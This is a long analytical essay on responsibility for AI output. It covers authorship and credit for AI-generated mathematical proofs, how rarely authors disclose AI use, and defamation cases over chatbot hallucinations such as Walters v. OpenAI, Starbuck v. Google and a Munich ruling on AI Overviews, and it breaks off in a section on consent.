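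Under these criteria, a paper produced with AI can have no author. Suppose an AI system has the main idea and drafts the proof, and a human checks and approves it and accepts responsibility. The system has done what the first two criteria describe but fails the accountability criterion. The human meets the accountability criterion but may fail the first, depending on whether checking counts as a substantial contribution.

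### What an AI system can answer for

The second premise depends on what "answer for" means. If it means responding to questions, AI systems already do this. Anthropic (2026) reports that after it released a result about the Riemann zeta function in August 2026, its model Claude revised the paper to make it clearer.

Accountability in the ICMJE's sense also involves having something to lose. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in January 2013 that they had proved the answer was yes. A gap in the argument came to light within days. When they could not close it, they withdrew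 the article and promised to announce nothing new until other specialists had reviewed it. In 2016 they published the parts that still held, including an idea that opened a new way to attack the problem.

A model could generate the same promise, but the company that runs it would decide whether to release the next paper, and as far as we know the model would feel no embarrassment. Because current systems lack this kind of stake, Butlin and Viebahn deny that these systems make assertions, though a system with its own reputation might one day have such a stake. COPE's other reasons are less persuasive. One author often signs the licence for all the others, and a company could declare the commercial interests behind its model, which readers would want to know about anyway.

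### Three results from late 2026

A byline gives credit for a paper, identifies who must answer for it, and helps readers judge how much to trust it. There is no need to distinguish these functions when the same people have the idea, check it and write it up, but there is when an AI system supplies the main idea.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. The byline reads "Claude, Anthropic". According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal research model found the proof on November 14, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it and worked with Claude on the wording.

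This byline records who had the idea more accurately than any list of human names would have. It is less useful to someone looking for a person to answer for the paper, because it names only a model and a company. A journal that follows ICMJE or COPE rules could not print the paper under that byline, but Anthropic posted it on GitHub, a code-sharing site where no editor enforces such rules. The credit also helps Anthropic, because Claude is its product.

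Readers hardly need the byline to decide whether to trust the result, because the paper comes with a Lean version whose main theorems were accepted by two external checkers. Reputation had been a poor guide to this problem. Per Enflo, who helped settle the corresponding question for the broader class of Banach spaces, posted a paper in 2023 arguing that the answer was yes for Hilbert spaces, and Claude's counterexample shows that he was wrong. But the Lean version differs from the paper in a few ways, which Anthropic listed. For example, the operator is a limit in a weaker sense in Lean than in the paper. Somebody had to judge that such differences were harmless, and it would help readers to know who did.

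Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song made the opposite choice in a paper they posted on November 23. It gives a deterministic method for connecting all the points of a network with the least total weight, in time proportional to the network's size. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three authors' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the argument, and simplified and clarified it.

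Here the byline identifies three people who will answer for the paper. It also gives readers some reason to trust the paper, since all three say they checked the argument carefully. Schwitzgebel thinks approving an AI's draft is weaker evidence than writing the paper, but verifying a proof step by step is much more demanding than approving wording. The byline misplaces only the credit, which the authors corrected in the text.

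A committee of five outside experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that the earlier work on which the construction rests is "not properly credited".

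Lean can't detect that second fault, because missing citations don't make a proof invalid. The committee therefore treats a proof's correctness and the fairness of its attribution as separate subjects for review. Under the ICMJE's principle, the humans who released the proof are responsible for the fault, and they could have asked a specialist to trace its sources. The committee did some of an author's work itself by checking whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. Its members have signed their assessment, so physicists know whom to ask about it.

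Mathematics produced by AI has raised concerns about credit for earlier work. In a remark posted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the mathematician Alvaro Lozano-Robledo regretted that somebody had to reverse-engineer examples found by Claude to learn that they relied on work by Noam Elkies and others. Then, in September 2026, questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the underlying worry is whether researchers can safely use AI labs' tools to work on unpublished discoveries.

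The invariant subspace paper did better. It acknowledges a debt to an October result of OpenAI's about a related but easier problem, and says Claude read the construction on November 5. Presumably Anthropic could give the exact date because it had records of what the model looked up. Such records can make an AI's recent borrowings easier to trace than a person's, since people often forget where they met an idea, but they don't help trace what a model absorbed in training. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) raises concerns about attribution and says mathematicians remain responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their work, according to the Lorentz Center, which hosted the workshop where the declaration began. Bachman replies in *The Leiden Declaration* that AI-generated proofs will probably multiply faster than human ones, so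 credit for human contributions may inevitably be diluted, and that none of the declaration's recommendations deals with this.

### How often authors disclose AI use

In these cases everybody knew that an AI had produced the result. But in a *PNAS* study, Peking University researchers He and Bu found that authors usually don't disclose their use of AI.

He and Bu first examined the AI policies of 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields. One language model sorted the policies into types, a second checked the sorting, and people settled the disagreements. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy. Of these, 3,556 allowed AI use but required disclosure, 27 banned it, and 2 allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu then estimated how much of the content of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025 was AI-generated. The estimate rose sharply after 2022,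 and as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

To measure disclosure, they searched the full text of about 164,000 papers. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, 76 disclosed AI writing help in the methods or acknowledgements, or about one in a thousand. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. They calculate that in the first quarter of 2025, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

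The figure of 76 probably understates how many authors disclosed something. Some journals ask for the statement in a separate section before the references, and a few collect it in the cover letter or submission system, so a search of methods and acknowledgements would miss it. Awesome Capital (2026) summarises two later research letters in which 3.3% of manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network's journals and 5.7% of those submitted to the BMJ's journals disclosed AI use. These rates are still low compared with the share of researchers who report using AI at some point in their work. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) puts that share at 62%, though it includes uses that leave no trace in a paper.

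The ratio of 40 to 1 is rough because it compares an estimated proportion of AI content with a proportion of papers. He and Bu acknowledge that their method works only on groups of papers and may mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text. Their full-text sample also overrepresents open-access publishers. They don't know when each journal introduced its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have any effect.

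The study's most important limit for authorship is that its method can't distinguish using AI to polish the writing from using it to produce the ideas. Among JAMA Network submissions that disclosed AI use, 68% said it was for correcting or refining language. An author who used a chatbot to fix her grammar still had the ideas in the paper, so her byline is accurate even if she doesn't mention the chatbot, but her silence would be seriously misleading if the chatbot had found the proof. The study shows that editors can't count on authors to volunteer AI use, but not how many bylines are false.

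He and Bu suggest that some authors don't know the rules and that others fear admitting to AI use would harm their reputation. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) emphasizes the second explanation. Bu told The Scientist, for *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that researchers are "voting with their keyboards" because the tools help them overcome language barriers.

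### Whether human signers take too much credit

The mathematician Giovanni Mongardi thinks that nobody can claim authorship of results in a world where AI proves them. In a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted, Mongardi compares two people. One buys a finished paper, perhaps rewrites it and learns what is in it. The other gives a known question to a language model, understands the answer and writes it down. Some people accept the second practice although everybody condemns the first, but Mongardi sees no way to distinguish them.

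The comparison is fair to people who hide what they did. It is less fair to Khanna, Putterman and Song, because the buyer's main offence is pretending that the work is his own, and they said plainly that the ideas were not theirs. But library databases, publication lists and other people's footnotes will include their three names without the statement about GPT-6.2 Astra. The ICMJE also forbids citing an AI as an author, so in journals that follow its rules the citation goes to a human.

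In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes deciding how much credit the signers should keep by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a human did it by hand. The remaining credit is for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics. The spanning-tree authors would keep little of this, because the problem was already famous and the decisive ideas came from the model. They would keep credit for taking responsibility and for whatever they added in simplifying the argument.

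Guo's rule is reasonable if credit measures only what a paper adds to the field, because a lemma that anybody can generate in a minute adds very little. It is too harsh if credit also measures what a person achieved. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, and people still admire a good game between humans. A hiring committee wants to know what a candidate can do, so it has reason to care that she proved the lemma without help, even if a machine could have.

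Readers need to know more than which parts came from a machine. Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, argues that a line such as "GPT-6 pro was used to prove Lemma 1, 2, and 3" only distributes credit. Mathematicians never had to describe their methods, since they all worked in much the same way, by reading, talking and thinking. Now that methods differ, Huiberts wants a full section, as long as a page, on how the authors used the model. Readers could learn from it how many attempts failed and what the humans checked, which a byline can't show. Guo would have authors describe what the tools did without advertising particular products, but the ICMJE is right to require the tool's name, because error rates can differ widely between models and readers can't look up the record of an unnamed tool.

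### Accountability without credit

If the ideas are the model's but humans must answer for the work, the people who sign it take on risk for little credit. Outside science, people commonly take responsibility for work that someone else produced. An engineer who approves another person's bridge design, for example, answers for it and gets a fee. Scientists are rewarded mostly with credit, so an honest signer of AI-generated work may get very little in return for checking it.

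Authors can gain more credit by hiding an AI's role than by disclosing it. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a paper earns its author 10 units of reputation if readers think the ideas are hers and 4 if they know an AI supplied them, and that she would lose 30 if exposed. Hiding the AI's role gains her 6, so she comes out ahead on average if the chance of exposure is below 20%. Detection is uncertain enough that many authors could reasonably guess their chance is lower. The authors He and Bu studied may be responding to this incentive. Journals can weaken it by punishing non-disclosure, and also by reducing the credit that authors lose when they disclose.

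One way is to reward checking and explaining as achievements in their own right. Guo already says that taking responsibility deserves credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, is moving in a similar direction. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledges that its rules for assigning credit date from a time when computers did much less, but the institute stands by their principles of correctness and of acceptance that comes from understanding. It has not said who, if anyone, could receive a prize for an AI's proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI will not claim the Navier–Stokes prize.

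Journals could also list who did the work separately from who is accountable for it. The ICMJE already encourages them to publish what each contributor did, because a byline doesn't show this. A contribution statement could say that a model found the main argument, while a named guarantor accepted responsibility for the paper. The *BMJ* already asks authors to name guarantors. This would keep AI systems out of the byline, as the ICMJE wants, without giving the human authors credit for the model's work. It would work only if databases recorded the statement as well as the names, and hiring committees read both.

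A company can also take responsibility for a work, as Anthropic in effect does with its Claude byline. This arrangement may well last for results that companies want to announce, because the company's reputation is at stake and it can afford to employ checkers. It does little for a researcher who gets a proof from a commercial chatbot, because the company that sold the subscription has not agreed to stand behind the paper.

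None of these arrangements is stable if the person answering for the work doesn't understand it. The group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on releasing its results, which according to Aaronson includes Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, describes the traditional norm in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Under this norm, authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. They also travel to seminars and take questions from colleagues. AI systems now produce arguments whose prompters can do none of this. Such a person can still truthfully report which model she used, what she asked it, and that Lean accepted the result. She can take responsibility as a witness to how the proof was produced, which is useful, but she couldn't answer a colleague's questions about the argument.

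## Defamation: whose statement it is and who is at fault

Scientists choose to take responsibility for a paper by putting their names on it, but defamation law holds people responsible for false and damaging claims about others whether or not they agree to it. Judges developed the law's rules for speakers who meant something by what they said, so the first lawsuits about chatbots have tested how well those rules work without such a speaker.

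The details vary between countries and between US states. In an American court, a person who sues for defamation generally has to show four things:

- The defendant made a false statement of fact about the claimant that would damage the claimant's reputation.
- The defendant communicated it to at least one other person, which lawyers call publication.
- The defendant was at fault.
- The statement did harm.

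Whether a sentence is false, and whether it is about the claimant, depends only on the words and the facts. Fault depends entirely on the source, because the court must ask what the defendant knew and how careful he was. The other elements depend partly on the source. The same accusation reads as fact in a news report and as a joke in a comedian's act, and it does more damage when it comes from someone people believe.

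How much fault a claimant must prove depends on who they are. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the Supreme Court required public officials to prove actual malice instead, and it later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't depend on spite. The Court based this rule on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because people who fear a ruinous lawsuit over an honest mistake may stop criticising the powerful.

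### One false sentence from four sources

Suppose Ellen Marsh looks after a school's charity fund and has never taken money from it. Four sources produce the sentence "Ellen Marsh stole money from the school fund."

Suppose a neighbour makes the claim about Marsh to another parent. If he made it up, he knew it was false. If he misheard a conversation at the school gate, he may only have been careless, and if the head teacher told him, perhaps not even careless. A court can ask him which of these happened. Only one person heard him, so the harm is probably small, unless that person was about to offer Marsh a job.

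Suppose a newspaper prints a false and damaging sentence about a woman named Marsh. Thousands of people read it, and many assume that a reporter checked it, which adds to the harm. A newspaper has no mind, but a reporter wrote the sentence and an editor approved it, and lawyers can find out what each of them knew. If Marsh is a private person, she has to show that the reporter or editor checked the sentence less carefully than journalists should. If she is the mayor, she has to show that somebody responsible for the article knew the sentence was false or seriously doubted it.

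A chatbot generates the sentence when a parent asks who runs the fund. It is just as false, and the parent may well believe it. But nobody at the company wrote it, approved it or had heard of Marsh. Her lawyers can't ask what the speaker believed, so they can only ask about other people's decisions, such as how the company trained the system, what warnings it gave and how it dealt with complaints.

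Finally, the parent copies the chatbot's answer into a neighbourhood group online. He read the sentence and decided to pass it on, so a court can examine his state of mind. Someone who repeats an accusation is generally held responsible as if he had made it himself, and hearing it from a chatbot is no better an excuse than hearing it from a person. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from an American think tank, predicts that people defamed by ChatGPT will find it easier to sue a newspaper that repeats the false claim than to sue OpenAI. The article welcomes this difference because it encourages journalists to check what a chatbot gives them.

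In the United States, Section 230 complicates this by shielding internet services and their users from liability for content that somebody else provided. It might protect a parent who only reposts the answer, although it is unclear whether a chatbot's output counts as somebody else's content for this purpose. According to the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with the law professor Eugene Volokh, the law does not protect AI-generated content. The company's own system produced the words, so the company can't say it merely hosted them.

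### *Walters v. OpenAI*

By June 2026 Volokh had counted nine American lawsuits over defamatory AI output. In some, the system allegedly invented an accusation. In *Battle v. Microsoft* it allegedly merged documents about two people with similar names. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes the eighth and ninth as cases about exaggeration. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X because their AI systems had told users that a federal court found he had committed securities fraud. The court had found only that he sold crypto tokens without registering them, and he settled the rest of the case without admitting anything. Newspapers often face claims like Grybniak's.

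Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, brought the first of these cases. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it could not open links. After Riehl tried twice more, ChatGPT generated a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation, and Riehl realised within 90 minutes that the summary was wrong.

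In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of a county court in Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, any one of which would have been enough.

The first was that the output did not state a fact about Walters. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that a claimant in Georgia must show that the words could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood them that way. OpenAI had repeatedly warned Riehl that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link. He also knew from experience that it sometimes made things up, and he was on the foundation's board.

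Context can keep readers from taking words as fact. As AEI recounts, the preacher Jerry Falwell lost a libel claim over an obscene parody in *Hustler* magazine because no reasonable reader would have believed it. But a parody works only if readers see that it isn't a factual claim. ChatGPT's summary looked like any other summary, and Riehl had unusually good reasons to doubt it.

A rule that a general warning protects a company against every reader would go far beyond Riehl's case. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if disclaimers are enough, no lawsuit of this kind can succeed. Defence lawyers can argue for something close to that. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* sets out the argument that no reasonable recipient could take a language model's output as a statement of fact, because the standard guidance is to verify it.

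That argument confuses doubting a claim with not seeing it as a claim. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right 95% of the time and reads in its answer that a man embezzled money will probably not hire him as treasurer. The warning has made her less sure of the accusation, but she still understands it as one. The defence will also get weaker as the systems get better. Inforrm, a British media law blog, notes that as people rely on AI more at work, it may become harder to assume that they doubt its output.

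Cason's second ground was that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent things. She replied that this would be strict liability, meaning liability regardless of care, because OpenAI could not operate a language model without being liable for every mistake. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he had not challenged OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". He also had not shown actual malice, since nobody at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false.

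Under her reasoning on negligence, a better-prepared claimant might succeed. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that New York University's Technology Law and Policy Clinic had urged the court to ask whether OpenAI could have used a different design that would have prevented the harm. For example, a claimant might show that OpenAI could, at little expense, have stopped ChatGPT from summarising a document it had just said it could not open. A test that only compares a company with its industry is less demanding. Eric Goldman's blog notes that OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard and so will nearly always meet it.

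The third ground was that Walters had suffered no harm, as he admitted when OpenAI's lawyers questioned him. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

This is a weak precedent for AI companies, since it comes from a trial court and the only reader did not believe the accusation. Yam News's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), which reviewed five disputes as of November 15, 2026, found no report of an appeal. None of the five had led to a court award of damages.

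### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Meta over false statements by its AI and settled in August 2025. That October he sued Google. His complaint lists 22 outputs from the previous ten weeks in which Google's AI products attributed invented offences to him, including sexual assaults, a shooting and a conviction for breaking a restraining order. Google did not argue that any of this was true.

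On July 24, 2026, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Neither side has gathered evidence at that stage, so the judge has to treat the claimant's factual allegations as true. In Delaware, she asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Google had also agreed to assume, for the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore does not settle whether AI output can be defamatory or whether Google defamed Starbuck.

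The ruling is more informative about fault. For the purposes of the motion, both sides accepted that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. Against an organisation, this means showing that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Nobody at Google wrote the 22 statements, but somebody there may have known that the system was generating them and let it continue.

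Starbuck's evidence for this is that he had told Google. In December 2023 he complained on X about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and tagged the company's chief executive. An employee wrote to him the same day, and wrote again the following February to say that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned. In July and August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs, Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department. Google objected that he had not attached those letters to his complaint and had sent them to lawyers, not engineers. Adams found it possible that the letters identified the same false claims and reached the people responsible, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. If Starbuck can prove all that, he will have evidence of malice.

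This is the main difference from *Walters*, where nobody had warned OpenAI about the false claim. In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), Volokh stresses that the malice has to be Google's, not the AI's. He thinks that continuing to publish after executives and lawyers knew of the falsehoods might be enough.

Notice is weaker evidence of fault for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because the chatbot may generate a different falsehood next time. Someone who reads a letter complaining that Google's AI places Starbuck at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, does not learn from it that the AI will later accuse him of shooting a man. But if the letters showed that the system repeatedly invented crimes for him, the people who read them had good reason to doubt the next one. That looks like recklessness, though *Walters* could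 support the opposite answer, since Cason required awareness that the specific output was probably false. Adams did not have to decide, because nobody had yet shown her what the letters contained.

She also put off deciding what effect Google's disclaimers had. The complaint didn't mention them, and she could not tell what they said, how prominent they were or whether people who looked up Starbuck had seen them. *Walters* did not help Google, because Cason had ruled after the parties had gathered evidence on these matters. Delaware law also does not require proof that the reader believed the statement.

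### The chatbot's "admission"

Starbuck's complaint relies partly on output from the system he accuses of lying about him. According to the complaint, Google's AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 separate users and attributed the falsehoods to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck could not portray its AI as habitually making things up and then ask the court to believe these statements.

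The two positions could both be right, since a source that is wrong about a man's criminal record might be right about how many people have asked about him. But neither statement deserves much weight as evidence. A person's confession is persuasive because he knows what he did and has a strong reason not to confess falsely. A chatbot usually has no access to other users' conversations or to the reasons for its own design, and nothing happens to it if it confesses. The exact figure doesn't make the confession more credible, since the system also gave an exact year, 2001, for an invented assault conviction. The best explanation for both the confession and the invented crimes is that the system generated answers that fitted the questions.

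Google's spokesperson similarly said in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot into misleading statements. Volokh, who is otherwise fairly sympathetic to Starbuck's claim, calls the admissions red herrings and does not consider them evidence. Adams kept them in the case because she could not rule out, at this stage, that the system tracks its users and can report on its own design. The figure of 2.8 million also helped Starbuck show that somebody other than himself had received the statements. Google's records should show whether the figure is right, and Starbuck's lawyers can now ask for them.

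Even if Google is liable for its chatbot's statements about Starbuck, it is not necessarily bound by the chatbot's statements about Google. A company can be liable for a harmful statement without having authorised the system to make admissions on its behalf. Similarly, the Hangzhou court held that a developer had not authorised its chatbot to offer compensation. Holding Google liable for an output also does not show that the output is true.

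### The Munich judgment

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), approached the question of responsibility differently (case 26 O 869/26). A German publishing house and a related company had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. When a user typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps, bills for services supposedly agreed in phone calls that never took place, and frequent name changes, and ended with advice on what to do. It also linked the publishers to two companies with which they had no connection. One of its sources was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

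German law treats anyone who causes an unlawful interference with another's rights as a *Störer*, or interferer. A direct interferer causes the interference, while an indirect one contributes to someone else's. Search engines have usually counted as indirect interferers because they only help users find other people's pages. They have to act only once someone alerts them to an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule also covered its overviews.

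The court rejected the argument because the overview was Google's own content. The overview summarised the search results in its own words and under its own headings, and above all it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and alone had influence over its algorithms, so it had to accept the results as its own. Google could also check an overview against the linked pages without contacting the people who wrote them.

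Google replied that the links let readers verify everything, and that readers know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse the person who made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines that people read without turning to the article. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. This is a good reply to the disclaimer defence in general, because a company that encourages customers to rely on its answers can't easily argue in court that nobody does.

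The publishers asked only for an interim injunction, an order that Google stop making the claims. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Such an injunction requires no fault, so the court did not have to consider what anyone at Google knew. Damages for this kind of wrong normally require intent or negligence in German law, so a claim for money would have been harder to win.

### Whether AI output is protected speech

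The Munich court classed the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, since "dubious" is a judgement. The German constitution protects opinions even when they are harsh or unfounded. The court accepted that Google can in principle rely on that protection despite being a foreign company, but it gave the protection little weight in this case.

One reason was that the opinion rested on a false factual basis, the supposed connection with the two other companies. This would count against a human critic too. The other reason was specific to AI, since an algorithm had produced the opinion and it therefore did not express any person's conviction. The court therefore saw the overview mainly as part of Google's business, and at most secondarily as a way for Google to take part in public debate.

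The court refused two of the publishers' requests. The first concerned a claim that they worked with a certain debt collector. The court found this claim not damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The publishers also wanted to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained that claim, though a reader might infer it. The court held that freedom of expression does not allow a ban on conclusions that readers may or may not draw for themselves.

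The point about conviction is persuasive as far as the speaker is concerned, because opinions are protected partly so that people can say what they think, and here nobody held the opinion. But free speech also protects audiences, who benefit from hearing fair criticism. If an AI system accurately reports that many customers have complained about a shop, shoppers have the same interest in reading the report as if a journalist had written it. The court's reasoning does not threaten such a report, because German law normally allows true statements of fact even when they are damaging. An AI-generated judgement based on true facts would be a harder case.

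American courts have not yet had to answer the question. The actual malice rule exists to protect public debate from the fear of lawsuits. A chatbot has no such fear, but its maker does, and may respond by making it refuse to discuss politicians at all. Protecting the company can therefore make sense for readers' sake, even if the output expresses nobody's opinion.

### Other German rulings, and appeals

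Vetrugno's Oxford law blog post, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, discusses the Munich decision alongside three other German rulings. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for its overviews under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied the law on personality rights to something a chatbot had made up. On May 12, 2026, a higher court in Hamm found a similar duty under unfair competition law. Vetrugno thinks the courts are converging on one answer under different statutes.

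The courts agree, but their answer isn't final. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, whose decision would guide other courts. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting the Munich ruling. The Munich judges also decided only on interim relief, for which the parties need to make their facts credible but don't have to prove them fully.

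### When nobody had the thought

Fault rules that depend on a speaker's state of mind leave a gap when an AI system produces a statement that no person had in mind. Crowell & Moring describe the simplest form of the defence, which is that if a hallucination involves no human choice, it can't involve knowledge of falsehood or reckless disregard. Yam News describes a similar difficulty in Taiwanese criminal law, where defamation requires an intention to spread the claim to the public and it is hard to say who has that intention when a program answers a question.

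If courts accepted this defence without limits, a publisher could reduce its liability by removing people from the process. Suppose two websites falsely report that a senator took a bribe. On one, an editor read the article, had serious doubts and published it anyway. The other publishes AI-written articles that nobody reads first. The senator has a good case against the first website and a much weaker one against the second, although the second took less care. A judge could avoid this result by treating the decision to publish unread text as reckless. But American judges have traditionally looked for actual doubts about the particular statement, and a person who never read the statement would not have had any.

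Courts have two ways of filling the gap. They can look for somebody whose state of mind does count, such as a manager who received a complaint and ignored it. Starbuck took this route, under which the first victim of an error usually gets nothing. Courts can also attribute the statement to the company because of what the company did, whatever anyone there was thinking. The Munich court took this approach, asking how the overview would appear to a sensible average user and who controlled the system. This is a legal form of adoption, in which the company adopts the statement by offering it to the public as an answer. If neither approach works, the claimant has no remedy. Walters got none, though he had also suffered no loss.

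The Munich court gave a further reason to attribute the false claims to Google. The linked websites had never made those claims, so the publishers could not sue them. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, the publishers might have had no protection against a falsehood that takes some work to expose. Attribution is more limited when a system accurately repeats a newspaper's error, because the claimant can then sue the newspaper.

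English law may need less adjustment because claimants generally don't have to prove fault. Disputes are therefore more likely to be about who published the statement, which Inforrm considers one of the most difficult open questions. But claimants must show serious harm to their reputation, which is hard when a chatbot gives an answer to only one user.

### Whether liability would suppress useful tools

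Cason's worry that strict liability would make language models impossible to operate is a serious one. If a system answers ten million questions a day about named people, and one answer in a million contains a serious invented accusation, it makes ten false accusations a day, or 3,650 a year, even though 99.9999% of its answers contain none. If each accusation led to large damages, the company might well stop the system from answering questions about people. Users would then lose many accurate answers, and the largest companies would be best able to pay the damages.

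There is some evidence that companies respond this way. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. He dropped the case, mainly because of the cost. Yam News reports that OpenAI corrected newer versions of ChatGPT, while older ones returned an error message when users asked about him. The error message protected Hood's reputation but kept users from learning that he had been the whistleblower.

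After the publishers in the Munich case complained, Google's overview changed and explicitly warned readers not to confuse them with the dubious company mentioned in a similar context, which suggests that more precise corrections are possible. Google attributed the change to machine learning, and the judges were not convinced that the old text could never return. Google also argued that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but it offered no evidence. The judges added that German courts had spared search engines from checking every page because the internet would be hard to use without them, whereas people can use a search engine well without overviews.

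The size of the danger depends on what a company must do. Correcting or removing a false claim after a complaint is fairly easy, so there seems to be little reason to require fault first. Damages for ignoring a well-founded complaint are also fair, since by then the company has had a chance to act. Damages for a first error are harder to justify without negligence, though the NYU clinic's question about safer designs would let claimants win when a company could have avoided the error at little expense. These rules would leave some victims of careful companies without compensation, just as some victims of careful newspapers go without it.

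Rules that begin with a complaint have another weakness, because people must first discover what a chatbot has told others about them. The subject of a newspaper libel can read it in print, but a chatbot's answer appears on one user's screen, and the next user may get a different one. Starbuck learned of one accusation only because a woman whose mothers' group had looked him up asked him about it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost $24.7 million in 2024 because of defamation by Google, whose AI overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. If customers read such a summary and choose another installer without mentioning it, the company may not know there is anything to complain about.

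## Consent: whose act it is and who is on the other side

Consent is valid only if the person entitled to give it, or someone acting with her authority, gives it. Defamation law is less strict about the source of a statement, since a court may hold a company liable for a defamatory sentence that nobody at the company had in mind.

Consent releases somebody from a duty. A hairdresser may not cut a passer-by's hair until the passer-by asks for a trim. Philosophers call this a normative power, meaning an ability to change what people owe one another by choosing to. Promising is another normative power, but it places a duty on the speaker. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (1996) compared these powers to magic, since a nod can remove a barrier to what other people may do.

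Agreeing to something does not always amount to valid consent. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, asks in what respects the person must be informed, free and competent. A patient too confused to follow the surgeon's explanation is not competent to agree to an operation. A patient who agrees under threat is not free, and one whose surgeon lied about the risks is not informed. Consent also has a scope, so a customer who asks a barber for a trim has not agreed to a shave.

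Correctly predicting that someone would agree is not the same as having their agreement. Suppose a woman has lent her neighbour her bicycle every Saturday for two years, so he can be almost certain that she will say yes this Saturday. If he takes it without asking, he takes it without permission, even if she would have said yes. She was free to refuse for a bad reason or for none, and he acted before she had decided. Better evidence about her would not help him, because permission requires an act of hers. If she had told him months ago to take the bicycle whenever he liked, he would have had permission without needing a prediction.

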